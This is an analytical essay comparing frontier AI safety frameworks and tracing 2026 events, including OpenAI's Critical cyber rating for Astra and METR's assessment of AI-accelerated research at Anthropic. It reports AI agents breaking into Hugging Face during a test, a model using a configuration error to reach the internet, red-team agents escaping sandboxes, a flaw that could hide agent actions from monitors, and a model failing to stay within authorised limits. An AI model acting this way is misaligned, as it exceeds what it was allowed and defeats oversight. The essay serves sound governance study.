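OpenAI's staff first run automated tests. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance which suggests that a model may have reached a level. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, which can conclude that the model has or hasn't reached the level, or ask for a deeper study by outside experts or in a laboratory. The group makes recommendations, but the chief executive, or someone he designates, decides. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

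At the High level, OpenAI must protect the model against theft during development and have safeguards against misuse before release. For cybersecurity, OpenAI must also guard against the model's own unauthorised actions before large-scale internal use. At the Critical level, safeguards must be in place during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model. In 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out what those safeguards should be, so the framework required it to "halt further development" until it had.

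The framework also contains a loose warning threshold. OpenAI starts work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a level, without waiting for a formal decision. It did this for cybersecurity in December 2025, when it announced that it would plan as though each new model could reach High. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), GPT-5 had scored 27% in August on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable systems, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had scored 76% in November. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High.

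The public warning therefore came about two months ahead. A similar warning about biology in June 2025 came a month before ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI rated High. OpenAI may have started work earlier, but both intervals are shorter than the three months a safeguard might take to build.

OpenAI's framework has no rule for lowering a model's level. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection, but its own model would keep its level. OpenAI would have to rigorously confirm the other developer's release, announce the change to its safeguards, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer.

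### Google DeepMind's alerts and Anthropic's thresholds

Google DeepMind is the only one of the three with a formal warning threshold. Each of its main levels, called critical capability levels, has a lower alert threshold that early warning tests are meant to detect. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the critical level, but sped up its work on safeguards because a later version might.

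Anthropic originally used AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. In May 2025 it applied the third level to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological or similar weapons. Anthropic called this step precautionary and provisional. Its tests had not shown that the model could give that much help, so the burden of proof was in effect on those who wanted weaker safeguards.

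| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Anthropic, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domains | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research, models that undermine human control | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by a model, automated research |
| Example of an entry criterion | Automates whole cyber operations against reasonably well-protected targets | Helps with major cyberattacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make known weapons |
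| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal group | Internal governance bodies | The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy |
| Before internal deployment | High: security controls, plus safeguards against the model's own actions for large-scale use of cyber models. Critical: safeguards during development | Security measures for each level, and a reviewed safety case before large-scale use of models that can greatly speed up AI research | No fixed bar, but Anthropic reports on the risks of important internal models |
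| Before release | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | A safety case that the governance body accepts | A published assessment of the model's risks and safeguards |
| How a level is lowered | No rule | A fuller assessment can find that an alert did not amount to the critical level | A new assessment can reverse a precautionary decision |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The table's last row has the least in it because none of the three companies has anything like the nuclear plants' fixed requirements for ending an emergency.

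### One tier always out of reach

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models and lists four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each danger, a company that signs must normally define measurable tiers based on what models can do, including at least one that its model has not reached. The company must also describe the safeguards it would use at each tier.

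The unreached tier matters because a developer whose model has passed every level has none left to serve as a warning. Critical is the highest level on OpenAI's scale, so if a model reached it for cybersecurity, OpenAI would have no higher level to monitor. Under the Code, a developer in that position has to add a tier or justify some other criterion for acceptable risk.

Companies must also estimate when they will have a model beyond the highest tier they have reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but they must explain their assumptions. This gives them a written forecast of lead time before anyone needs it, and the rule would be useful even to developers outside Europe.

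OpenAI responded to the Code with a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which also covers a Californian law on frontier AI. When OpenAI (2026) announced it in May, it said the *Preparedness Framework* was still the foundation of its approach. The older document therefore guided OpenAI's decisions when its next model turned out to be unusually good at hacking.

### How GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical level

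In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI learned of the attack a week later, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI was by then testing Astra internally, but Astra was not involved in the attack.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and tests from the previous few days. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet new security requirements, such as isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection of the weights.

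OpenAI declared on 1 September that Astra had reached the level and explained why in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. But it might have seen some of those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, using far less text, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

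Experts then tested Astra on a browser and an operating system, both well protected. In the browser, it combined new flaws into an attack that ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web file. In the operating system, it started with an ordinary account and gained full control.

The criterion requires success in "many" critical systems. OpenAI described two, though it may have tested others. The framework doesn't specify a number, so the managers had to decide whether the results were enough. Judging by the published evidence, they chose the more cautious reading.

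OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. At first, only a small group of testers received Astra's most advanced cyber functions. The framework had prescribed some of the steps, but OpenAI decided on others as it went.

| Step | Had the framework prescribed it? |
|---|---|
| Strengthening safeguards from 7 August, before the level was certain | Yes |
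| Pausing Astra work that missed the security requirements | Partly. It called for extra safeguards on a model forecast to reach Critical, but OpenAI wrote the requirements and chose a partial pause at the time |
| Pausing some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack | No |
| Holding back the largest training run until 28 August | No. OpenAI chose the run and the conditions for restarting it |
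| Declaring Critical on 1 September | Yes, though the criterion left much to judgement |
| Restricting the strongest cyber functions | Partly. It listed access for trusted users as one possible safeguard, without requiring it |

The instruction to halt is the hardest step to judge. OpenAI kept developing Astra on a smaller scale after 7 August, but it had not yet formally declared the model Critical. By the time it did, new security requirements were in force and OpenAI considered them sufficient, so it could argue that it had already met the condition for continuing.

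OpenAI's 2025 framework set out detailed standards only for the High level. In it, OpenAI expected to publish an update before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewrite was under way, but Astra came out before the update did. Outsiders therefore had no predefined Critical standard to check the safeguards against.

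OpenAI's figures suggest that the safeguards had improved a great deal. When testers tried to trick Astra into helping with forbidden cyber tasks, it refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face attack, Sol targeted the surrounding systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Separate filters and monitoring still have to catch the forbidden requests that Astra doesn't refuse, about one in twelve. The framework sets no pass mark for these figures.

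### A deadline of thirty minutes

After the attack, OpenAI wrote the most specific response in the whole sequence. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that examines each token a model processes and passes suspicious activity to more thorough automated investigators. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

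This rule resembles the nuclear plants' 15-minute deadline, and it makes stopping the default. OpenAI also aims to issue each alert within 30 minutes of detection, so a serious incident should run for at most about an hour after the system detects it, compared with the week it took to learn about the Hugging Face incident. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation needed to run the models it covers. The rule also depends on the monitors detecting the activity.

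A rule that calls for a fast response is only useful if people can follow it at any hour. OpenAI's 2025 framework gave safety drills a lower priority than the earlier version did, in favour of constant attempts by testers to defeat the safeguards. Those attempts show whether a filter or a monitor works, but not whether three teams can agree in half an hour, which a drill would show.

### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

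On 20 September another research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet during training. OpenAI paused training its most capable models until 1 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. Before restarting, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of the research environment. According to OpenAI's statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, some escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet. OpenAI then fixed the weaknesses they had used. It found no route that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors.

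METR and Redwood Research, two outside AI safety organisations, disclosed in October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found a flaw that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but neither had verified this, according to The Straits Times.

Both of OpenAI's long pauses in training followed an incident, which is a lagging indicator, rather than a model reaching a capability level. OpenAI itself judged when it was safe to start again. The pauses show that a company can stop for safety reasons without a rule that forces it to, but this approach relied heavily on the incidents being mild enough to learn from.

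The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is closer to how a framework is meant to work, because OpenAI acted on a test before release. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company had dropped its planned October launch after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised limits in internal tests. The 2025 framework lists following instructions as one kind of evidence that a model is safe, but it doesn't say how often a model may fail. The decision was consistent with the framework, but the framework didn't require it, and a manager under more pressure could have used the same document to defend a release.

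OpenAI has since tried to turn some of these decisions into rules. On the day of the Journal's report, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company was still working on a framework to make this official. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out separate protections for research, internal deployment and release. A review before each stage would give the company three chances to stop a model instead of one.

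On 5 November OpenAI released a second model at the Critical level, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted customers. The model had helped develop working attacks on 588 previously unknown flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI planned to extend access to all approved customers in that programme within weeks. In 2025 the only response listed for the Critical cyber level was to halt until OpenAI had set a standard. A year and a half later, OpenAI's response in practice was to limit access to customers it had vetted.

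### Criteria without test scores

The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High threshold for cybersecurity vague and says it is unclear how much assurance OpenAI would need about its safeguards against misuse. It also points out that the criterion is based on automating cyber operations, so it could miss a model that makes human hackers far more effective well before it automates anything.

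OpenAI answers the first complaint by arguing that a fixed score would soon be out of date and that a developer might train its models to stay just below it. The Astra tests support this argument. The model would have passed a threshold of, say, 80% on ExploitBench, but nobody could have told from the score whether it had learned to hack or had seen the answers. Human experts with a real browser gave a better assessment.

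OpenAI already chooses indicative scores for its automated tests in advance. It could publish these scores for each new model, along with the test harness and settings, and still let experts overrule the result in writing. Readers would then know when OpenAI had departed from the plan, and in which direction.

*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* also objects to the removal of two lower levels, Low and Medium. OpenAI said it removed them because they played no part in its work. The post argues that they helped people think about how dangerous a model was and how far it had moved up the scale. For an alert system, this is a good argument, because Medium could have served as a warning threshold if OpenAI had attached an easy response to it, such as more frequent tests. Without that level, OpenAI relied on its managers to notice when a model seemed likely to reach High.

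### Tiers based on expected harm

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), from a group convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes sorting AI systems by the harm they can be expected to cause, as the nuclear and aviation industries do, rather than by capability. Expected harm depends on what a model can do, which capability tests measure, and also on who has access to it, how skilled they are, how well their targets are defended, and which safeguards are in place.

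Suppose a model would raise the yearly chance of a $10 billion cyberattack from 1% to 3%. The added expected harm would be 2% of $10 billion, or $200 million a year. If a safeguard stopped three-quarters of the extra attacks, the added harm would fall to $50 million a year. If the boundary between two tiers were $100 million a year, the safeguard would move the model into the lower tier.

Tiers of this kind would provide a way to move back down to a lower level, which the companies' frameworks lack. They would also show when an unchanged model has become more dangerous, for instance because criminals have found a better way to use it.

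Expected harm is difficult to estimate. If the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the model in the example might add anywhere from $20 million to $2 billion of expected harm, and nobody could say which tier it belonged in. Caputo and colleagues accept that some estimates are too uncertain to use. For those dangers, they would describe scenarios and set tiers by how much of a scenario has come true. They would use tiers based on capability only as a last resort.

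They consider cybersecurity a promising place to start because it has established ways to estimate risk and systems for reporting attacks. They also expect AI to exploit easy flaws in weak systems before difficult ones in strong systems, so minor harm would give warning of major harm. The events of 2026 make it look less dependable that this warning would come early enough. OpenAI treated a model as High for the first time in February and declared one Critical on 1 September, about seven months later. Incident reports that take months to collect and analyse would have left little of that time for a response.

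Estimating expected harm also requires information that developers don't have, such as the abilities of particular groups of attackers. Caputo and colleagues suggest that government AI institutes supply this information and classify each system several times, starting with an estimate before pretraining. Google DeepMind already includes additional expected harm in its criteria, although its alerts still come from capability tests. This combination is probably the best available for now, because developers can run capability tests before the harm occurs.

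### Internal use comes first

Many of the frameworks' strictest requirements apply at release, when staff and AI agents may already have been using the model for months. METR found that most policies include tests during training, but these help only if developers act on the results.

OpenAI's framework covers more than this criticism suggests. It includes agents used only internally if they substantially advance the frontier, and it requires safeguards during development at the Critical level. But another unreleased OpenAI model played a key role in the Hugging Face attack, according to Fortune. OpenAI's monitoring at the time focused on internal deployments and the largest training runs, which the company considered the most dangerous, and did not cover all training and test runs in which models had tools.

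OpenAI has largely conceded the point since then. It extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, and to every use of Astra with tools. A duty that begins with training is harder to define than one that begins with release, because a model in training changes from day to day and has no launch date to work back from. A developer can solve this by naming the checkpoints that require a review and, if a review is missed, giving the model no access to tools until the next decision.

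### A policy that its author can rewrite

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the best-known promise in its safety policy, which since 2023 had committed it to pausing the development of more powerful models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The new version does not require a pause when Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic instead publishes a roadmap of planned safeguards and regular reports on risk, and it separately lists the measures it thinks the whole industry should adopt.

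Anthropic gave several reasons. If it stopped while less careful developers carried on, they would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose the ability to study the most advanced models. It often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. One company could not achieve some of the safeguards it had promised for later levels, such as protection against the most capable state hackers, without government help. When Anthropic wrote the first policy, it had hoped that other developers and governments would adopt similar rules, but too few did.

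Chris Painter of METR, who read a draft, saw the change as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were falling behind AI's capabilities. He worried that without clear thresholds, the danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Another problem is that under the new condition, Anthropic is least bound to stop when several companies are about to build dangerous models at once, because that is when competition is closest.

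Anthropic's argument about pausing unilaterally is serious, but it supports dropping the promise to pause more than it supports loosening the requirements for safeguards, which protect people from Anthropic's own models whatever its competitors do. The reports partly compensate by letting outsiders see more of the company's reasoning, but outsiders still can't tell in advance what Anthropic will do when it concludes that there is a serious danger.

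The timing of smaller changes matters too. In May 2025, about a week before it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4, Anthropic dropped the requirement that those safeguards stop certain sophisticated insiders. The narrower standard may have been more realistic, but because the change came so close to the release, people could not tell whether Anthropic had corrected a mistake or weakened the standard to meet its schedule.

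OpenAI can also change its framework through its ordinary decision-making process. In November it gave four outside organisations, including METR, access to its internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. They can report on how well its safeguards work, but such access doesn't let them stop a training run or block a change to the framework.

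Both companies now look partly to shared rules. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed common limits on capability on 1 December 2026. Each company would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate before its models went past a limit. For the first limit, it would mainly have to show that it could still monitor what its models were doing.

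OpenAI would base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other tests. Perplexity follows directly from a model's loss, so developers can forecast it unusually well from smaller models. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. A limit based on perplexity alone could have missed much of the progress that made GPT-5 better than GPT-4.5. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.

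## AI speeding up AI research, followed from measurement to response

The limits OpenAI proposed in December 2026 would apply to what a model can do. A company can also limit how fast its models improve, as Anthropic had done in July. Faster research is an unusual warning sign because it brings every threshold closer at once, including those for hacking and biology.

AI that speeds up AI research can create a feedback loop. If AI does much of a company's programming and runs many of its experiments, the next model is ready sooner. That model does even more of the work, so its successor may come sooner still. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* points out that each round leaves less time to check that a model is safe before it helps build another. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI systems building better versions of themselves.) Since a speed-up shortens every lead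 time, a company that notices one should recheck all its warning thresholds, even if no model has crossed any.

### Forethought's proposal

Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), a rough research note, proposed an alarm for this loop. It sets the danger point at AI that could make a developer's software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. Software progress means getting more from the same chips through better algorithms, data and scaffolding. A developer that used to halve the computation needed for a given level of performance every year would, at triple speed, halve it every four months, cutting it to an eighth within a year. Forethought compares this to going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in one year with no extra training computation.

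Forethought suggests that developers act when the pace of progress has doubled and AI is a plausible cause, because waiting for it to triple would leave no time to prepare. To rule out a lucky streak, a developer would need to see three years' worth of progress in 18 months, but one year's worth in six months is enough if AI is very likely the cause. Developers would measure their progress every two months.

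This sign gives no warning if a single new model takes a company from slightly faster progress to triple speed. Forethought therefore adds a test of whether AI can do research tasks on its own. A developer might choose ten tasks and argue that a model that can do fewer than five won't speed up research much. The test works if any model that could triple the pace is unlikely to fail it, even if the test doesn't measure the speed-up.

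At either sign, the developer would stop development unless it already had strong protective measures, above all these:

- security that keeps both a well-resourced state and the company's own best AI from stealing the weights
- training, isolation and monitoring that together prevent an AI with its own goals from tampering with its successors
- a responsible outside organisation that must approve high-stakes decisions, including a decision to speed up

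Forethought also suggests a speed limit, under which a company would work out how fast it can safely improve its models and promise not to go faster. The limit would allow an exception if keeping to it meant falling behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. Anthropic made a similar exception when it revised its policy in February 2026.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that the danger from automated research was very low. METR reviewed that argument and agreed with the conclusion, but not because of the evidence in the report. The report cited a staff survey that was small and loosely worded, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially long before it automated all of it. It asked for evidence that would reveal a speedup at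 that earlier stage.

The policy that took effect in July has a threshold for the speed-up itself. METR's Ajeya Cotra describes its two conditions in a blog post, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research.
- The cause is plausibly AI's automation of research, as opposed to faster growth in computation or other inputs.

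Anthropic's threshold is probably a good deal higher than Forethought's sign of doubled progress, although both refer to a doubling. Forethought would measure software progress alone, while Anthropic counts overall progress, part of which comes from using more computation. Cotra estimates that software would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress on its own. That puts Anthropic's threshold close to Forethought's danger point, although the two use different baseline years.

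According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal, and to be monitoring all of its AI development, by the time it reaches the threshold. Because these safeguards are due by then, it is a critical threshold, although METR calls it an "early warning threshold". Anthropic has lead time only because the word "expects" lets it act on a forecast.

### What eight times as much code means

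Until November 2026, the public evidence came mostly from Anthropic's own figures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were producing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Tom's Hardware lists other figures from the same source. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged. Its success rate on the hardest and vaguest programming tasks had risen by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up some training code. Claude Opus 4 made the code roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Nobody outside Anthropic had audited these numbers.

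In a note published in July, METR (2026) estimated how much the eightfold increase in code might raise research output. If programming used to take up half of a researcher's time, a standard economic formula gives about 2.8 times (8^0.5) as much research per person. Every formula METR tried gave more than 2 times as much. But METR assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and Anthropic's caveat calls that assumption into question.

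Researchers who work 2.8 times as fast don't make AI progress 2.8 times as fast, because they also need chips to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, where labour and computation for experiments are equally important, algorithms improve faster by only the square root of the gain in labour. Suppose also that better algorithms used to provide half of all progress and growing computation the other half. Then

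overall speed-up = ½ + ½ × √(labour speed-up)

| Researchers work faster by a factor of | Algorithms improve faster by | Overall progress is faster by |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 3 | 2 |
| 12 | 3.5 | 2.2 |

Eight times as much code might therefore mean only a third more progress. The formula doesn't account for the easiest ideas being used up. Cotra allows for that and guesses that a lasting doubling requires researchers to work about ten times as fast, though she calls the figure very uncertain.

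People who use AI every day are not a reliable source for the labour figure. In April, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had made its staff four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests taking this to mean that Anthropic benefits as much from AI as it would from having its technical staff work four times as fast without AI, including in meetings and while thinking. Redwood Research considered the claim very unlikely to be true in this sense.

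Survey results also depend on the wording of the question. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported gain in the value of the work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. People may use AI for extra tasks that are quick but not worth much.

An experiment would be better than a survey, but experiments have become harder to run. METR (2026) began a second trial with programmers in August 2025 and asked them to do some tasks without AI, but a growing number refused to take part. The people who benefit most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the measured speed-up would be too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who signed up.

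### Estimating a change of slope

Anthropic can avoid the question of productivity by measuring how fast its models' scores rise. It uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which METR calls AECI. An analyst fits one straight line to the models before some date *T* and another to the models after it, joined at *T*:

score = *a* + *b*₁*t* before *T*

score = *a* + *b*₁*T* + *b*₂(*t* − *T*) after *T*

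Here *t* is time in years, and *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the points gained per year before and after the break. The speed-up is *b*₂/*b*₁. If scores rose by 15 points a year and then by 28.5, progress became 1.9 times as fast.

The result depends heavily on where the analyst puts the break, especially when few models come after it. Anthropic tried three positions when it assessed Mythos Preview in April, as *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the model's documentation, shows:

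| Break placed at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The largest figure is the least trustworthy because the second line covers only a couple of months and its slope depends largely on Mythos Preview. That model's score was also uncertain, since few benchmarks were hard enough for it.

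The table can't show whether Mythos Preview was a single jump or the start of a faster pace. Suppose it put Anthropic six points ahead of a trend that rises 15 points a year. A year later, the company would still be six points ahead of the trend if this was a single jump, but 21 points ahead if the pace had doubled to 30 points a year.

METR had scores for later models, which can distinguish a single jump from a steeper trend. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9, according to Zvi. More importantly, the new scores continued the steeper line instead of returning to the old slope, as they would have after a single jump.

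### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR examined Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models and data on training computation, algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and the amount of code written. METR also interviewed about 15 key Anthropic employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

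METR found that Anthropic's index scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Chan and Huamani write in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the models improved as much on benchmarks in that year as in the two years before it.

METR's overall judgement was more cautious. Most of the staff on the project thought that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that the team did not fully agree. The narrower interval reflects uncertainty in the slope of the line fitted to the scores, while the wider one also allows for the chance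 that the index measures progress poorly. Both ranges include values well below 2, so METR could not determine whether Anthropic had reached its threshold.

METR then looked for the cause of the steeper line. Anthropic was certainly using more computation than a year earlier, but steady growth in computation wouldn't change the slope. If training computation grows fourfold every year, it adds about the same number of points each year. Computation would steepen the line only if it grew faster than before, and METR confidently ruled this out after seeing the company's figures.

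Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up, but 80,000 Hours reports that these factors can't explain why it has lasted. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's best guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, a figure METR calls uncertain. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, the acceleration is the extra 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7. On this simple reading, AI alone would have brought Anthropic to about 1.7 times its earlier pace. Anthropic's policy requires only that AI be a plausible cause of the doubling, not that AI alone double the pace.

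The 80% seems to conflict with what Anthropic said in the spring. Anthropic interviewed the people behind Mythos Preview's advances and concluded that AI had not helped them significantly. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes this statement, including Anthropic's admission that it was the evidence the company could least substantiate in public. Both accounts may be right, because METR also thinks that other causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share grew later.

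For now, AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. CNA reports that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training. METR saw some signs that this would soon change.

The most striking numbers in the assessment are among its weakest evidence. In interviews and informal polls on the company's chat system, employees who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. That was twice what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. METR found these answers hard to interpret, and had criticised Anthropic's earlier survey on similar grounds. Cotra notes that the figure is surprisingly close to her own estimate of about ten. But her estimate assumes that AI had roughly doubled the pace, so the match does little to confirm that it had.

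### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Their agreement let Anthropic redact anything that was not already public. METR could say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the conclusions depended on the redacted material.

Readers can't see METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI, or its analysis of what might slow progress, which matters just as much for a forecast. METR reported finding no convincing evidence of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, computation or data over the next 12 months, but said its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more details. An expert who could read the analysis might spot a bottleneck that METR missed.

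Much of the evidence would have had several plausible interpretations even without redactions, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it. METR therefore concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them.

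Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the redactions on the day METR published. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said that many of its conclusions matched his own (statement printed in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

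His argument about a roadmap is a good reason to leave out methods. It is a weaker reason to leave out totals, such as how fast training computation grew, because a competitor would learn little from them and readers could use them to check METR's most confident claim.

### An easy test or a slow start

METR lists several reasons why its estimate might be too high. The index consists mainly of tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. Developers can train models on such tasks with reinforcement learning, so progress on them may be faster than on work that calls for judgement. Naam's reading of OpenAI's internal figures also suggests that the estimate may be too high, since the length of real research tasks that AI could complete there stayed nearly flat from June to October.

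Naam's figures come from another company and measure something else, so they don't directly contradict METR's. But they are a good reason not to assume that a company whose scores rise twice as fast is getting twice as good at research.

The baseline is the other main weakness. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the past year's progress look faster. The policy's threshold compares current progress with the *fastest* sustained rate before AI contributed much. If that rate was 20% higher than METR's baseline, a speed-up of 1.9 would shrink to about 1.6, and Anthropic would be well short of the threshold.

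The speed-up of early 2024, about 90% on Epoch AI's own index, also shows that progress can nearly double in pace with little help from AI. In another analysis, Epoch AI compared several curves and found that two separate trends fitted best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models. One of its four measures showed no acceleration. Epoch AI published both analyses before METR's assessment, so neither is a response to it, but they show why the shape of the curve isn't enough to identify AI as the cause and why the redacted evidence matters so much.

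METR also says its estimate might be too low, because some growth rates had risen further in recent months and the index had sometimes understated how much models improved in real use.

### Whether the loop feeds itself

A company that has doubled its pace of AI research may keep speeding up, stay at the new pace or slow down again. The outcome depends on how much each improvement in AI speeds up research, and how much harder the next improvement is because researchers have used up some of the easier ideas.

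Suppose each doubling of capability makes research 30% faster but makes the next doubling require 20% more work. If one doubling takes four months, the next takes 4 × 1.2/1.3, or about 3.7 months, and each one after that is shorter still. If the percentages are swapped, the next doubling takes about 4.3 months, and progress gradually slows. AI speeds up research in both cases, but progress accelerates only when the speedup is larger than the increase in work.

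Researchers disagree about which case is closer to reality. In July, Whitfill and Cunningham of METR presented *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper that models whether the feedback loop could be strong enough to keep progress accelerating. Cunningham and his co-authors consider it weak, but they wrote before METR's assessment and could not consider its findings.

The assessment is some evidence against them. Anthropic kept up the faster pace for a year, and METR saw no strong diminishing returns. By Cotra's reasoning, AI must have helped more and more just to keep the pace steady, because ideas get harder to find. But the pace stayed roughly constant over that year instead of continuing to rise, and a new method can provide easy gains for a year before they run out.

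Some forecasts go much further. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. Zvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and may have automated nearly all of it by the end of that year. These dates assume that nothing slows progress, and the evidence for that assumption is mostly redacted. Still, neither outcome can be ruled out, which is reason enough for an alert system to cover both, because a company that waits to find out whether the feedback loop is strong may have very little time left to respond if it is.

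### From "not yet" to yes

On 14 August, Anthropic published its second risk report, covering February to July. It still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before, because its models had saturated its best research tests, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The main finding, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), was that AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, though the company did not believe it had doubled the pace.

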